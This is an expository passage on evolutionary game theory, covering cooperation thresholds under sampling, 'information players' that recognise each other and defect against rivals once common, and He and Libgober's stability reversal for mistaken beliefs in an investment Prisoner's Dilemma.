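Learners who estimate the cooperative share from a sample would also make such mistakes, but mistakes help much less when everyone has the same threshold. Suppose that 45% of the players in A cooperate, and each player observes 100 random moves and cooperates in the next period if at least half of those moves were cooperative. Only about 18% of players will see enough cooperation, so the share falls to 18% and then to almost nothing. If it starts at 55%, it rises to about 87% and then to nearly 100%. Sampling errors make some players misjudge whether the share is above 50%, but they don't get a small group of cooperators past that tipping point.

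Differences between learners seem to promote cooperation in other models too. In the simulations in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026), populations were more likely to become cooperative when their members learned at different speeds, and when the population was larger.

Rioting differs from cooperating with strangers because defectors gain from every early cooperator they meet, while people who haven't joined a riot gain nothing by exploiting those who have.

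### Strategies that depend on their own numbers

A player might do better by changing its behaviour as its own group grows. In *The Art of War*, Lee, Harper and Fryer (2015) designed an "information player" that works out from past play who else is using its strategy and estimates their share of the population.

In its first ten rounds with each opponent, the information player chooses the moves that reveal most about the opponent's strategy. Another information player will choose the same moves, so this opening also lets them recognize each other. Even when 5% of moves are random errors, an information player can correctly identify 98% of the opponents hardest to tell apart from information players, while mistaking 10% of fellow information players for rivals. Without errors, three rounds are enough for perfect identification.

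Information players always cooperate with each other, but how they treat rivals depends on their numbers. Their aim is to maximise the difference between their own average payoff and their rivals', which for a large population is

f(S_II − S_RI) + (1−f)(S_IR − S_RR),

where f is the share of information players and S_IR, for example, is what an information player earns against a rival. Take the payoffs of A, an error rate of 5% and tit-for-tat rivals. Ignoring the opening rounds, the lead over the rivals is:

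| How information players treat tit-for-tat | When they are very rare | When they are nearly everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | +0.36 | −0.05 |
| Always defect | −0.36 | +0.95 |

Because of the errors, tit-for-tat players cooperate with each other only half the time and earn 0.5. When information players are rare, they earn 0.86 if they keep cooperating with tit-for-tat players, so cooperation gives them a lead. When they are common, they earn most of their payoff from each other and can increase their lead by defecting against tit-for-tat players, who then earn almost nothing. In this example, they should switch to defection when they reach about 42% of the population.

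Lee and colleagues simulated populations of 100 in which the more successful strategy tends to spread. A single information player took over a population of permanent defectors in about 5.5% of simulations and a tit-for-tat population in about 44%, compared with 1% for a mutant with no advantage. None of the simpler strategies they tested, which remember only the previous round, displaced the information players. However, Lee, Harper and Fryer (2014) acknowledged in an earlier version of the paper that a rival might succeed by mimicking another type of player.

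The result only partly answers the problem of strangers. Every player meets every other player in each generation, so information players can observe the same opponent many times. They also aim to beat their rivals rather than to earn as much as possible. When they switch to defection against tit-for-tat, their payoff in those matches falls from 0.86 to 0.14, and the rivals' payoff falls from 0.995 to almost nothing. A learner that maximized only its own payoff would have kept cooperating.

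Beliefs can also become more useful as they become more common. He and Libgober (2020), in *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability*, describe an investment game with the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which a high investment counts as cooperation. For one choice of their numbers, the payoffs convert to g = 1 and l = 3. Players with correct beliefs always defect. Others mistakenly believe that something reduces productivity by a fixed amount. To reconcile this belief with the productivity they observe, they have to overestimate how strongly productivity responds to investment, and the less people invest, the more they overestimate it. If the true response is 1 and the supposed reduction is 6, the results are:

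| | Mistaken players are very rare | Mistaken players are nearly everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Their estimate of the response | 3 | 2.5 |
| They cooperate with each other | Yes | Yes |
| They cooperate with correct players | Yes | No |
| Their average payoff | −3 | 1 |
| Average payoff of correct players | 0 | 0 |

When mistaken players are rare, they learn almost entirely from matches with defectors, and their estimate is so high that they cooperate even with defectors. When mistaken players are common, they learn mostly from cooperating with each other, and their estimate is lower but still high enough to keep them cooperating with each other. If the random variation in productivity follows a normal distribution, they stop cooperating with defectors entirely once they make up about 43% of the population.

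He and Libgober call this a stability reversal, and prove that it can't happen between two groups whose beliefs about the game are fixed. It requires players who learn from experience, because what they learn changes as the group grows. The model shows that a belief can hurt the first people who hold it but help once enough others share it. The mistaken belief in the model is about productivity, though, so the model doesn't show that learners would come to believe in higher and higher cooperative shares.

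It also depends on players knowing which group each partner belongs to. If they didn't, both groups would face the same mixture of partners and would have to treat everyone alike. Players with correct beliefs would then choose the best reply to that mixture, so mistaken players could never earn more.
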